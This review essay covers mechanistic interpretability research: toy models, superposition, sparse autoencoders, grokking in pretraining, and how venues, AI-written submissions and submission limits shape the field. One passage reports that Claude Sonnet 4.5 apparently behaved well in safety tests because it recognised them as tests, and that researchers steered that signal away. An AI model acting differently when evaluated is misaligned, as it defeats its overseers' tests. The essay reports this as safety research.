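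Some details proved less general. In 2023, Anthropic reported that the regular shapes also depended on how long the networks trained and how many features were available to store. Adding features could make the shapes neater even when the network did not store the extra ones, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Anthropic published the toy model, which had five features in two dimensions, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website it runs for its own interpretability research. The site sometimes prints comments from outsiders and from people who reviewed early drafts. Publishing there did not require a conference committee to judge whether the toy model was relevant to language models.

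### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Researchers would like to separate any features that a language model stores in overlapping directions. The 2022 paper suggested doing this with dictionary learning, an older technique for describing data as combinations of a few items from a long list. The widely used form of this technique is the sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations (its internal signals) into features.

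A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of values $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version, training makes

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Given enough examples from the pentagon network, each of them just two numbers, a sparse autoencoder should find the five arrows.

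In 2023, Anthropic was far from sure that this would work on language models, and its first experiments were inconclusive. It used synthetic data with 32 dimensions and a known number of features to test ways of choosing the number of features. The features it extracted from real networks often looked meaningful, but could have been "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others".

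The technique then spread quickly. By mid-2024 researchers had used it to find millions of features in models with billions of weights, and changing some of these features changed the models' behaviour. This progress was only partly due to the toy model, since dictionary learning is decades older and Sharkey and colleagues had already tried sparse autoencoders on superposition. But the toy model gave researchers a reason to expect that the technique would work.

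The results since then have been mixed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A feature that appears in one run but not the next is hard to attribute to the language model. In a badly tuned autoencoder, between 10% and 50% of the features never or almost never activate.

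A feature can also fail to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A detector based on the general feature would miss such cases. Newer autoencoder designs reconstruct activations more accurately, but they weren't reliably more useful in benchmark tests from 2025. The review suggests that methods trained on labelled examples may be more dependable for finding a particular concept. Some researchers now retrain the language model together with the autoencoder so that the model's features overlap less. This makes the features easier to recover, but the researchers are then studying a modified model.

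The review also calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. A neuron can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough room for every feature, and sparse autoencoders can find meaningful features where there is no superposition, so neither observation proves superposition. Researchers have applied the toy model's method to language models, with serious problems, but they have not confirmed the mechanism. A reviewer who demanded proof in 2022 that large models use superposition would still not have it in 2026. Meanwhile, researchers used features from this line of work to find out how Claude counts characters.

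### Delays in language model pretraining

The studies that report grokking-like delays in language model pretraining had to change the definition of grokking, and the changes weaken the comparison.

Li and colleagues, whose study of OLMoE appeared at ICLR 2026, acknowledge that a text can meet their test for memorisation before the model has trained on it. In a modular addition experiment, success on unseen examples would count as generalisation, which is what grokking delays. Part of what they measure as memorisation may therefore be generalisation.

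OLMoE sends each token through only some of its parts, known as experts, and the researchers also recorded which ones it used. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, different texts took more similar routes through the experts, and the experts chosen in successive layers also became more alike. This supports the idea that learning continues when the loss looks flat. It isn't evidence of a switch from memorising to a general solution, because the routes could become more alike for other reasons as training goes on.

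Muckatira and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues gave each saved version of the model extra training before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone, and that the study had no separate set of held-out examples.

Muckatira and colleagues tried to supply such a set. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on web text, and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A pair counted as exposed if the key phrase from either sentence, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", had appeared word for word in the training text. In the 60-million-weight model, exposed pairs generally reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps before unexposed pairs.

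This comparison is clearer, but the delay is much shorter than the million-step delay that Power and colleagues reported. The models were saved only every 100 steps, so the shortest delays span just one save interval.

The choice of grammar tests also matters. Muckatira and colleagues started with 67 and removed those that the models learned too early or not at all, along with others that didn't suit the method, which left six. Their main results cover five, because they dropped one that showed no delay. They report this openly, but the finding is better described as a delay in five of six selected tests. They also showed that random groups of the same size didn't produce the delay, which rules out group size as the cause but not word frequency. Phrases that appear in web text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn those first.

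Searches for ordinary grokking outside the usual toy settings have mostly failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that grokking occurs almost exclusively in narrow artificial tasks, and finds no evidence that the quantitative results on it carry over to large-scale pretraining. Grokking can fail to appear even on arithmetic. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports training a transformer with 10.6 million weights on sums for 1.5 million steps. The model answered the sums it had trained on almost perfectly, but got none of the 40 held-out combinations right. This was one preliminary run, and grokking depends so heavily on the settings that a single failure shows little.

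Nikankin and colleagues studied how arithmetic developed in a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, using saved versions from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The rule-following neurons accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no earlier mechanism that these neurons replaced. A grokking-like switch should have left traces of an earlier mechanism. The switch could have happened before step 23,000, but the model was still poor at arithmetic then.

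Some abilities do appear suddenly in pretraining. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern, so that after A B C A B it helps the model predict C. Anthropic first described these heads in tiny transformers with only attention layers, and later found them in much larger language models. They form within a short stretch of training, just as the model gets sharply better at using earlier text. Induction heads are the clearest case of a toy mechanism later found in large models, and they can form without the model first memorising its training data.

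Grokking research has been more useful for its method, measuring a network's internals throughout training, than for the phenomenon it set out to explain. Nanda and colleagues used this method to show that the addition network made internal progress before its performance improved. In one study of a language model that fills in missing words, attention to grammatical structure developed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing it delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat.

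### The missing failures

Researchers still discuss addition, superposition and induction heads because these results were later found in language models. Later reviews have little reason to mention a toy paper from 2022 whose mechanism nobody ever found elsewhere. Failed searches are also less likely to be reported, since a team that looks for a toy circuit in a language model and finds nothing may never write it up. Nobody seems to have followed all the toy papers from a given year, so the share whose results also appear in language models is unknown.

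Such a study could begin with every submission to ICLR 2023, including rejected and withdrawn papers. It would need a fixed rule for what counts as a toy paper, such as requiring that the network be trained only on synthetic data and that the main claim be about how the network works. Two well-known successes came from that conference, so the researchers should add submissions from the years before and after. They should also include workshop papers, TMLR papers and work published on laboratories' own sites, because conference submissions alone would miss *Toy Models of Superposition*.

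Assessors would first write down what each paper implies about larger models, without looking at later work, so that they couldn't stretch a vague claim to fit what researchers eventually found. Then they would search later work for tests of those implications. They should count a mechanism as found only if an experiment that intervenes on a pretrained model supports it, since a similar-looking pattern isn't enough. A method would count if someone had used it to learn something new about such a model. Citations would go in a separate column. At least two people should judge each case, since they could easily disagree, as the case of addition shows.

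Untested papers would be the main difficulty. Suppose the study found 80 toy papers, researchers had looked for the mechanisms of 12 in language models, and they had found 6. The success rate is 50% among the papers tested but 7.5% among all of them. If every untested mechanism would also have turned up, the true figure would be

$$\frac{6 + 68}{80} = 92.5\%.$$

The team could narrow this range by running the experiments itself for about ten of the untested papers, chosen at random. Researchers choose which toy results to follow up partly by how promising they look, so the rate among randomly chosen papers might well be below 50%.

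The study would also need a comparison group of interpretability papers from the same years that examined pretrained language models from the start. Their findings may not carry over to newer models either, and if they fail as often as toy results do, small size isn't the problem. The ICLR reviews would show which toy-model papers reviewers doubted would scale. If the results of those papers carried over as often as the rest, those doubts would have been a poor guide to which results would last.

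## How publication venues steer interpretability research

Authors who expect main-track reviewers to doubt a toy model can publish the work elsewhere, and several of the best-known results first appeared outside the main tracks. Power and colleagues presented grokking at a workshop, Anthropic put its superposition paper on its own website, and Nanda posted his analysis of modular addition on a forum before it became a conference paper.

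The choice of venue affects researchers' careers as well as how many people read their papers. In explaining the submission rules for its 2027 conference, ICLR writes that peer review helps institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. A doctoral student who will soon need a job therefore has much more reason to study what reviewers like than someone with a secure post at a company.

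### Routes outside the main tracks

Workshops are the easiest venues to get into. Review is usually light, and authors can show unfinished work to the people most likely to understand it. They can often publish it again later. TMLR, for example, accepts work that has appeared at a workshop publicly declared non-archival, though it refuses expanded versions of conference papers. However, workshop papers get less scrutiny, and they earn authors less credit because employers who count publications usually give them little weight.

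A laboratory that publishes on its own website faces no deadlines, page limits or rejection by outside reviewers. This works best for laboratories that already have an audience. Researchers read about a toy model on Anthropic's site partly because Anthropic published it, and a student who posted the same study on a personal page would probably have few readers.

On a forum, anyone can post a result the day they finish it and discuss it frankly, as Rohin Shah did with his team's work on grokking. But forum posts bring little formal credit, and nobody has to check them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that useful corrections end up scattered across blog posts, Twitter threads, chat servers and private messages, and that some disappear.

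TMLR gives up the least scrutiny. Every paper that passes an initial check goes to at least three reviewers, who can't submit their final recommendations until two weeks after all the reviews are public. Rejected submissions stay online, although their authors may remain anonymous. The journal is much smaller than the main conferences. It published more than 900 papers in 2024, up from 550 the year before, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). Interpretability researchers do publish major work there, including *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. A TMLR paper can also reach a conference audience. NeurIPS included one about methods for finding circuits in its 2026 programme.

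### Growth at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The workshop closest to toy-model research is becoming crowded. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, seven months later. The organisers had room for about 200 posters in 2026, so they accepted other papers as virtual posters if they met the workshop's standard.

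Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (roughly 200), which accounts for more than a quarter of the workshop's growth. The share of submissions from people who were first author of more than one also rose over that period, from 6% to 19%. One person was first author of six.

The organisers, who are specialists in the subject, sometimes read an abstract three times and still did not understand what the paper claimed. They suspected that language models had written many of the submissions, so they ran every paper and review from the three workshops through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

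They largely followed the method that NeurIPS (2026) had used on submissions to its position paper track. Pangram divides a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. A flagged window may also contain human writing, so a paper can score 100% even if a language model didn't write every sentence.

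Audits have put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. The NeurIPS track chairs also ran it on 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and all scored below 50%. In a test on ten passages, it did not flag proofreading or light copy-editing, but it did flag text that a language model had written from a one-sentence plan.

The scores depend a good deal on window size. Ten papers written by ChatGPT averaged 100% with the standard windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 62% with windows of about 50. Among the position papers submitted to NeurIPS, the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7% when the chairs changed from standard windows to 100-word ones. A comparison between years at the same setting is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Pangram also assesses only the wording, so a paper's score doesn't show whether the research was done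 well.

Pangram flagged 17% of the workshop's 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written and half as at least partly AI-written. In 2024, it classified almost every review as human-written. These figures are rough because many answers on a review form fill only one or two of the text windows that Pangram classifies. AI-written reviews also appear outside interpretability. Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* reports that Pangram flagged 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-written.

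Review still seems to have separated stronger papers from weaker ones. More than 90% of spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their windows flagged, while rejected papers had the most flagged text. The organisers also rejected 59 submissions before review, each after an organiser had read the paper and found an incomprehensible abstract or seriously fabricated references.

AI-written reviews made this selection harder because they gave AI-written papers higher scores than human reviews did. Papers that read as heavily AI-written received an average recommendation of 3.82 from reviews that read as AI-written and 3.08 from reviews that read as human. This difference could arise because the two kinds of review covered different papers, so the organisers looked at 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received at least one review of each kind. On the same paper, scores from AI-written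 reviews were 1.38 points higher on average. The gap is large, but the sample is small, and reviewers who let a language model write for them may be more lenient or less careful anyway.

The organisers didn't count toy-model studies separately, so their figures don't show whether these studies became more or less common. The AI-assisted submissions may well include many of them, because small networks take little compute to train and an AI agent can run the entire experiment on a computer. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents", partly because agents can test its findings by intervening on a network. The chairs of another conference, COLM, have coined the word "slopterpretability". Someone could find out whether toy-model studies became more common by reading the abstracts from all three workshops and counting those in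 which researchers trained networks only on synthetic data.

### Limits on submissions

TMLR now limits how much each author can submit in a year, after single-author submissions increased thirteenfold in one year. Under a flat limit, a nine-author paper would count as much toward each author's limit as a solo paper, even though nine people share responsibility for the reviewing it requires. Dividing the count equally among coauthors would be fairer, but authors could then greatly reduce how much a paper counts toward their own limits by adding people who had done nothing.

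Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes a compromise. Each author of a paper with $n$ authors pays the price of a solo paper divided by

$$H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n},$$

which mathematicians call a harmonic number. For nine authors it is about 2.83, so each pays roughly 35% of the solo price. Each extra name reduces the charge by less than the one before. Under this rule, a researcher with a budget for two solo papers could instead join five papers with nine authors.

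TMLR uses a version that is more generous to large teams. An author can submit two papers a year alone, or nine if each has nine authors. A solo paper therefore uses half of the author's annual budget, and a nine-author paper uses a ninth of each author's. Someone who has already submitted one paper alone can still join four nine-author papers, because

$$\frac{1}{2} + 4 \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.94.$$

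TMLR gives reviewers and action editors double the submission budget. Every submission counts against the budget, including those TMLR rejects without review, and a paper can be submitted only if all its authors have enough budget left.

TMLR is the venue that requires the least evidence of significance from toy-model researchers, so its submission quota affects people whom the journal suits. A researcher who works alone and explains small networks one task at a time can submit only two such papers a year, and so has a reason to combine several tasks in one paper. This might improve the papers, since a second task helps to show that a method isn't specific to the first. The quota doesn't favour research on language models, because it applies equally to papers on any subject.

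ICLR's new submission limits could have more influence on what newcomers study. For 2027, no author may appear on more than 20 submissions, and authors may submit only one paper on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Studying a small network is a natural first project for someone without much money or experience. But a newcomer who can submit only one paper a year might choose whichever seems safest. If reviewers had a reputation for disliking toy models, even an undeserved one, it could then discourage newcomers from submitting such work.

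### Whether reviewers push researchers away from toy models

Reviewers could discourage toy-model research by asking for results on larger models, which adds computing costs and weeks of work. Researchers without a partner like the one Gontier and colleagues had may avoid the problem by choosing a different project from the start. The easiest alternative is to download a small language model such as GPT-2, as Wang and colleagues did for their work on indirect objects. Pressure from reviewers might move researchers from toy models to small pretrained ones without bringing them much closer to the largest systems.

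ICLR's stated aims allow this kind of pressure. It wants authors to make their findings "as robust & comprehensive as possible" before they submit, and an explanation of one small network rarely looks comprehensive. It also describes significance as "entirely subjective" and says research communities are defined by their shared taste in problems. If most of a community prefers large models, toy-model studies can get poor reviews even when every reviewer follows the instructions.

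All this makes the claim plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Nobody seems to have asked researchers whether they dropped toy-model projects because of the reviews they expected, or measured how much work reviewers' requests added.

Jeffares and van der Schaar provide the best-known numbers on the other side. They searched papers accepted at the main conferences in 2024 for the exact phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket". At least one phrase appeared in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. Each conference accepted about 2,000 to 4,000 papers that year, so the share was around 4 or 5% at each. All three also hosted workshops that invited work on such phenomena.

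Reviewers clearly hadn't driven these subjects out of the main conferences. The counts can't show much more than that, since they include passing mentions. Much of the research on lottery tickets aims to make networks smaller rather than explain them. The search would miss a study of how a small transformer matches brackets unless its text included one of the phrases. The search also covers only accepted papers from a single year, so it gives neither an acceptance rate nor a trend. Jeffares and van der Schaar collected the numbers only to show how much attention these phenomena receive.

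A better test would compare what authors work on in the two years after ICLR narrowly accepts or narrowly rejects their toy-model papers. Luck partly determines which of these papers get in, so if the rejected authors moved to language models noticeably more often, the decisions probably influenced them. ICLR publishes the names of rejected authors after the process ends, so the information is available.

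### Other reasons for the move to real models

Some leading researchers have explained why they moved away from toy models, and their reasons have little to do with reviewers. Nanda made clear in his review of the modular addition work that he already considered algorithmic tasks "largely played out". Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, has said he no longer thinks people should work on it as a research area, because it isn't the most interesting problem available.

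Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the modular addition result had made him think researchers might come to understand everything important inside a network. He still thinks this was worth trying, but says it "just hasn't worked out very well". Real models turned out to be too messy to understand completely enough to rule out hidden deception. He once saw a small chance that interpretability would achieve something much bigger, but now sees a high chance that it will be moderately useful.

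In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced a corresponding change of direction, which it had begun about a year earlier. It had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers essential for making very capable AI safe. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which resemble what they will eventually need to do. The team urged others who share its goals, in universities as well as companies, to do the same.

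In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda gave two examples that had influenced him. In one, Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in its safety tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers compared the model's internal signals on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference, without having to reverse-engineer the model first. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so its behaviour in them was informative again. Nanda added that the study had only recently become possible, because earlier models weren't capable enough to show the behaviour.

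The second example came from the work of Nanda's own team on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve scores for how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's signals, and Nanda thinks it learned little from this. It learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders for something. They were good at suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but simpler tools such as probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

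These reasons explain the timing better than pressure from reviewers does, because reviewers were already asking for bigger networks in 2020, whereas models that recognise safety tests are recent. A company laboratory can also pursue its own priorities without a conference's approval. Nanda says that when the team does curiosity-driven work, it aims to check after two weeks whether a project has produced anything true and useful. The team could spend that time studying the training records of Google's latest models instead of a toy model.

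Calls for practical results had also been circulating on forums for years. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a forum debate from December 2023, one participant wanted every line of research to have either a clear argument for its eventual usefulness or some empirical grounding, most simply improvement at a task over time. Forum readers who care mainly about AI safety can put as much pressure on a topic as a conference programme committee can.

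### The case for full reverse-engineering

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, set out the opposing view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants to understand fully how neural networks work. One of his main reasons is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is actually going on. He thinks the project is far from dead, and cites as evidence of progress increasingly simple circuits that pass strict tests, including his team's work on networks trained so that most weights are zero. Such networks are easier to take apart because each component has few connections. This programme still needs small, simplified networks, so at least one major laboratory still has a reason to study them.

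The ambitious and pragmatic sides disagree about what interpretability should deliver. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that full understanding could provide guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and asks what comparable benefit the pragmatic approach offers. Nanda answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that no method will provide such a guarantee for a neural network, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them. If he is right, the lack of guarantees isn't a weakness specific to his approach. But ambitious work can be worthwhile without a perfect guarantee, since a partial understanding of a mechanism can still expose a fault that a behavioural test would miss.

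*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects on more practical grounds that if researchers judge work by whether it improves a chosen score, they will keep the methods that beat the alternatives, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The modular addition study would have failed such a test in 2022, though it later influenced research into language models. Nanda's experience is a good reply and shows that the choice of score matters on both sides of the argument, because his team spent months improving reconstruction scores and learned little about networks from doing so.

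A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. The point is fair, but it doesn't help anyone decide which curiosity-driven projects to support. It is a better argument for variety in research than for toy models in particular. With every group following DeepMind's advice, nobody would be ready to take over if the practical approach were to stall.

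*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* holds that each camp is right about something important but also misses something. It credits the practical camp with testing ideas against real behaviour and data. A toy-model researcher can adopt that habit without switching to a different model, for example by predicting which inputs a small network will get wrong before running it.

Lawrence Chan worries that the early algorithmic tasks drew attention away from messier behaviour. If he is right, the main conference tracks may have steered researchers towards toy models for a time. After ICLR's decisions on grokking papers in 2023, ambitious students could see that finding a neat algorithm in a small network was a way to succeed. This effect would be hard to separate from the appeal of the problems themselves, which need little compute and have satisfying answers. But it would count against the view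 that conferences have always pushed researchers away from toy models.

### Two communities with different venues

Where researchers publish also depends on which community they belong to. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe trace a split between an older group that grew out of language-processing research and a newer one that calls its work mechanistic interpretability. They argue that "mechanistic" has become partly a label for a community, and that people use it in several conflicting senses. These range from only studies that make claims about causes inside a network to all interpretability research.

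The older group built its own venues within language processing. In a talk, Wiegreffe (2024) dated its first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, to November 2018 and the first interpretability track at a major language-processing conference to July 2020. The newer group relied much more on forums, chat servers and laboratory websites. Both groups now have workshops. The ninth BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Budapest in October 2026, alongside a language-processing conference (BlackboxNLP, 2026), and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has met at ICML and NeurIPS.

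This split matters for toy-model papers because the two groups have different habits and have read different work. A reviewer from language processing may know of earlier work that the authors missed and correctly object that the paper isn't new. The same reviewer may expect real sentences and find a task with numbers odd. A reviewer from the newer group will probably know the modular addition paper well and expect more than another circular representation. Some of what looks like hostility to small networks may come from sending a paper to the wrong community. Authors can't choose their reviewers, but they can reduce this risk by citing both literatures.

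Lan and colleagues, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, note that online publication also helped the newer group grow quickly. People without a university post could read the latest work, ask its authors questions and run their own experiments on a modest budget. Toy models suited these conditions. If the field moves to conferences and large models, outsiders may find it harder to join, regardless of how reviewers judge small networks.

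### A conference track for refutations

A published toy result may be wrong, and the main conferences have no good way to correct it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each create a track for papers that challenge earlier ones. Submissions would go through the usual review process, and the criticised paper's authors could take part.

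Their case rests on a list of disputes. One concerns networks trained on path integration, the task of tracking one's position from one's own movements. A paper in *Nature* and two NeurIPS spotlights had reported that such networks naturally develop representations like those in mammals' brains. Schaeffer and other researchers later found that the representations came from subtle choices the original researchers had made, rather than from the task. Toy models are open to the same mistake, because the people who design the task and the network can build in the answer without noticing.

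Critics have little incentive to publish. One researcher found that a new training method looked good only because it was compared with a badly tuned baseline. He reported this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he thought the field wouldn't value one. Even a published critique may reach few people. One that appeared in the online journal Distill has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Public comments on ICLR papers are even less visible.

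Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely on anecdotes and that each dispute probably has another side. Several of the cases also involve their own work. But their basic argument is sound, because a determined critic can spend a year on a paper that a reviewer had only a few weeks to examine. The proposed track would also cover work whose results are correct but whose presentation misleads. Davis's criticism of the synthetic mathematics problems is one example, and he had no obvious conference to send it to.

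Toy models would work well in the critique track that Schaeffer and colleagues propose, since a critic can retrain a small network in an afternoon. But the proposal targets influential papers, so critiques of little-known toy studies might not qualify. Reviewers would still have to decide whether a correction matters, and someone who thinks a counting network is trivial will probably think the same of a mistake in it. NeurIPS's category for negative results, new in 2026, may already suit some critiques. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest a pilot, which would show how many other critiques lack a venue.

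### Continuous review

Lan et al. want to add a permanent form of checking to ordinary peer review. They start from a disagreement between Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. over how small networks learn to compose permutations. Both groups' papers passed peer review. A third team later found that each was partly right, and that their different methods had prevented a direct comparison.

The proposal, which Lan and colleagues published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has three parts. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and small extensions on a shared platform, where others could comment or revise at any time. The community would turn checks that prove useful into written guidelines. A system would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which claims are in doubt when an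 experiment or assumption fails.

One such check is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare its purpose to that of an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis appeared to show the salmon responding to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run so many statistical tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. Several interpretability methods also produce convincing explanations of random networks. The check takes minutes on a modular addition network, and a conference reviewer could far more reasonably request it than an experiment on a chatbot.

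Continuous review would have helped with the dispute over rearrangements. The two teams could have run each other's tests on the same trained networks, perhaps long before a third team wrote a paper about the dispute. Continuous review would also preserve results too small to publish, such as a retrained network that used a different algorithm.

The main difficulty is getting people to do the work. Lan and colleagues accept that the platform would be of little use without an active community, and they call for building that community. A replication posted there may help the field, but it won't help a student get a job unless employers start to count it. An open platform would also attract the kind of submission that overwhelmed the workshop in 2026. Experts would then have to sort through machine-written replications as well as machine-written papers.

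Software could take over some of the checking. Tan is developing a system that tests whether an interpretability study followed its own plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. He argues that by 2025 the difficulty had shifted from getting AI agents to run experiments to knowing when to trust them. Small networks with known algorithms would be the natural first test for such a system.
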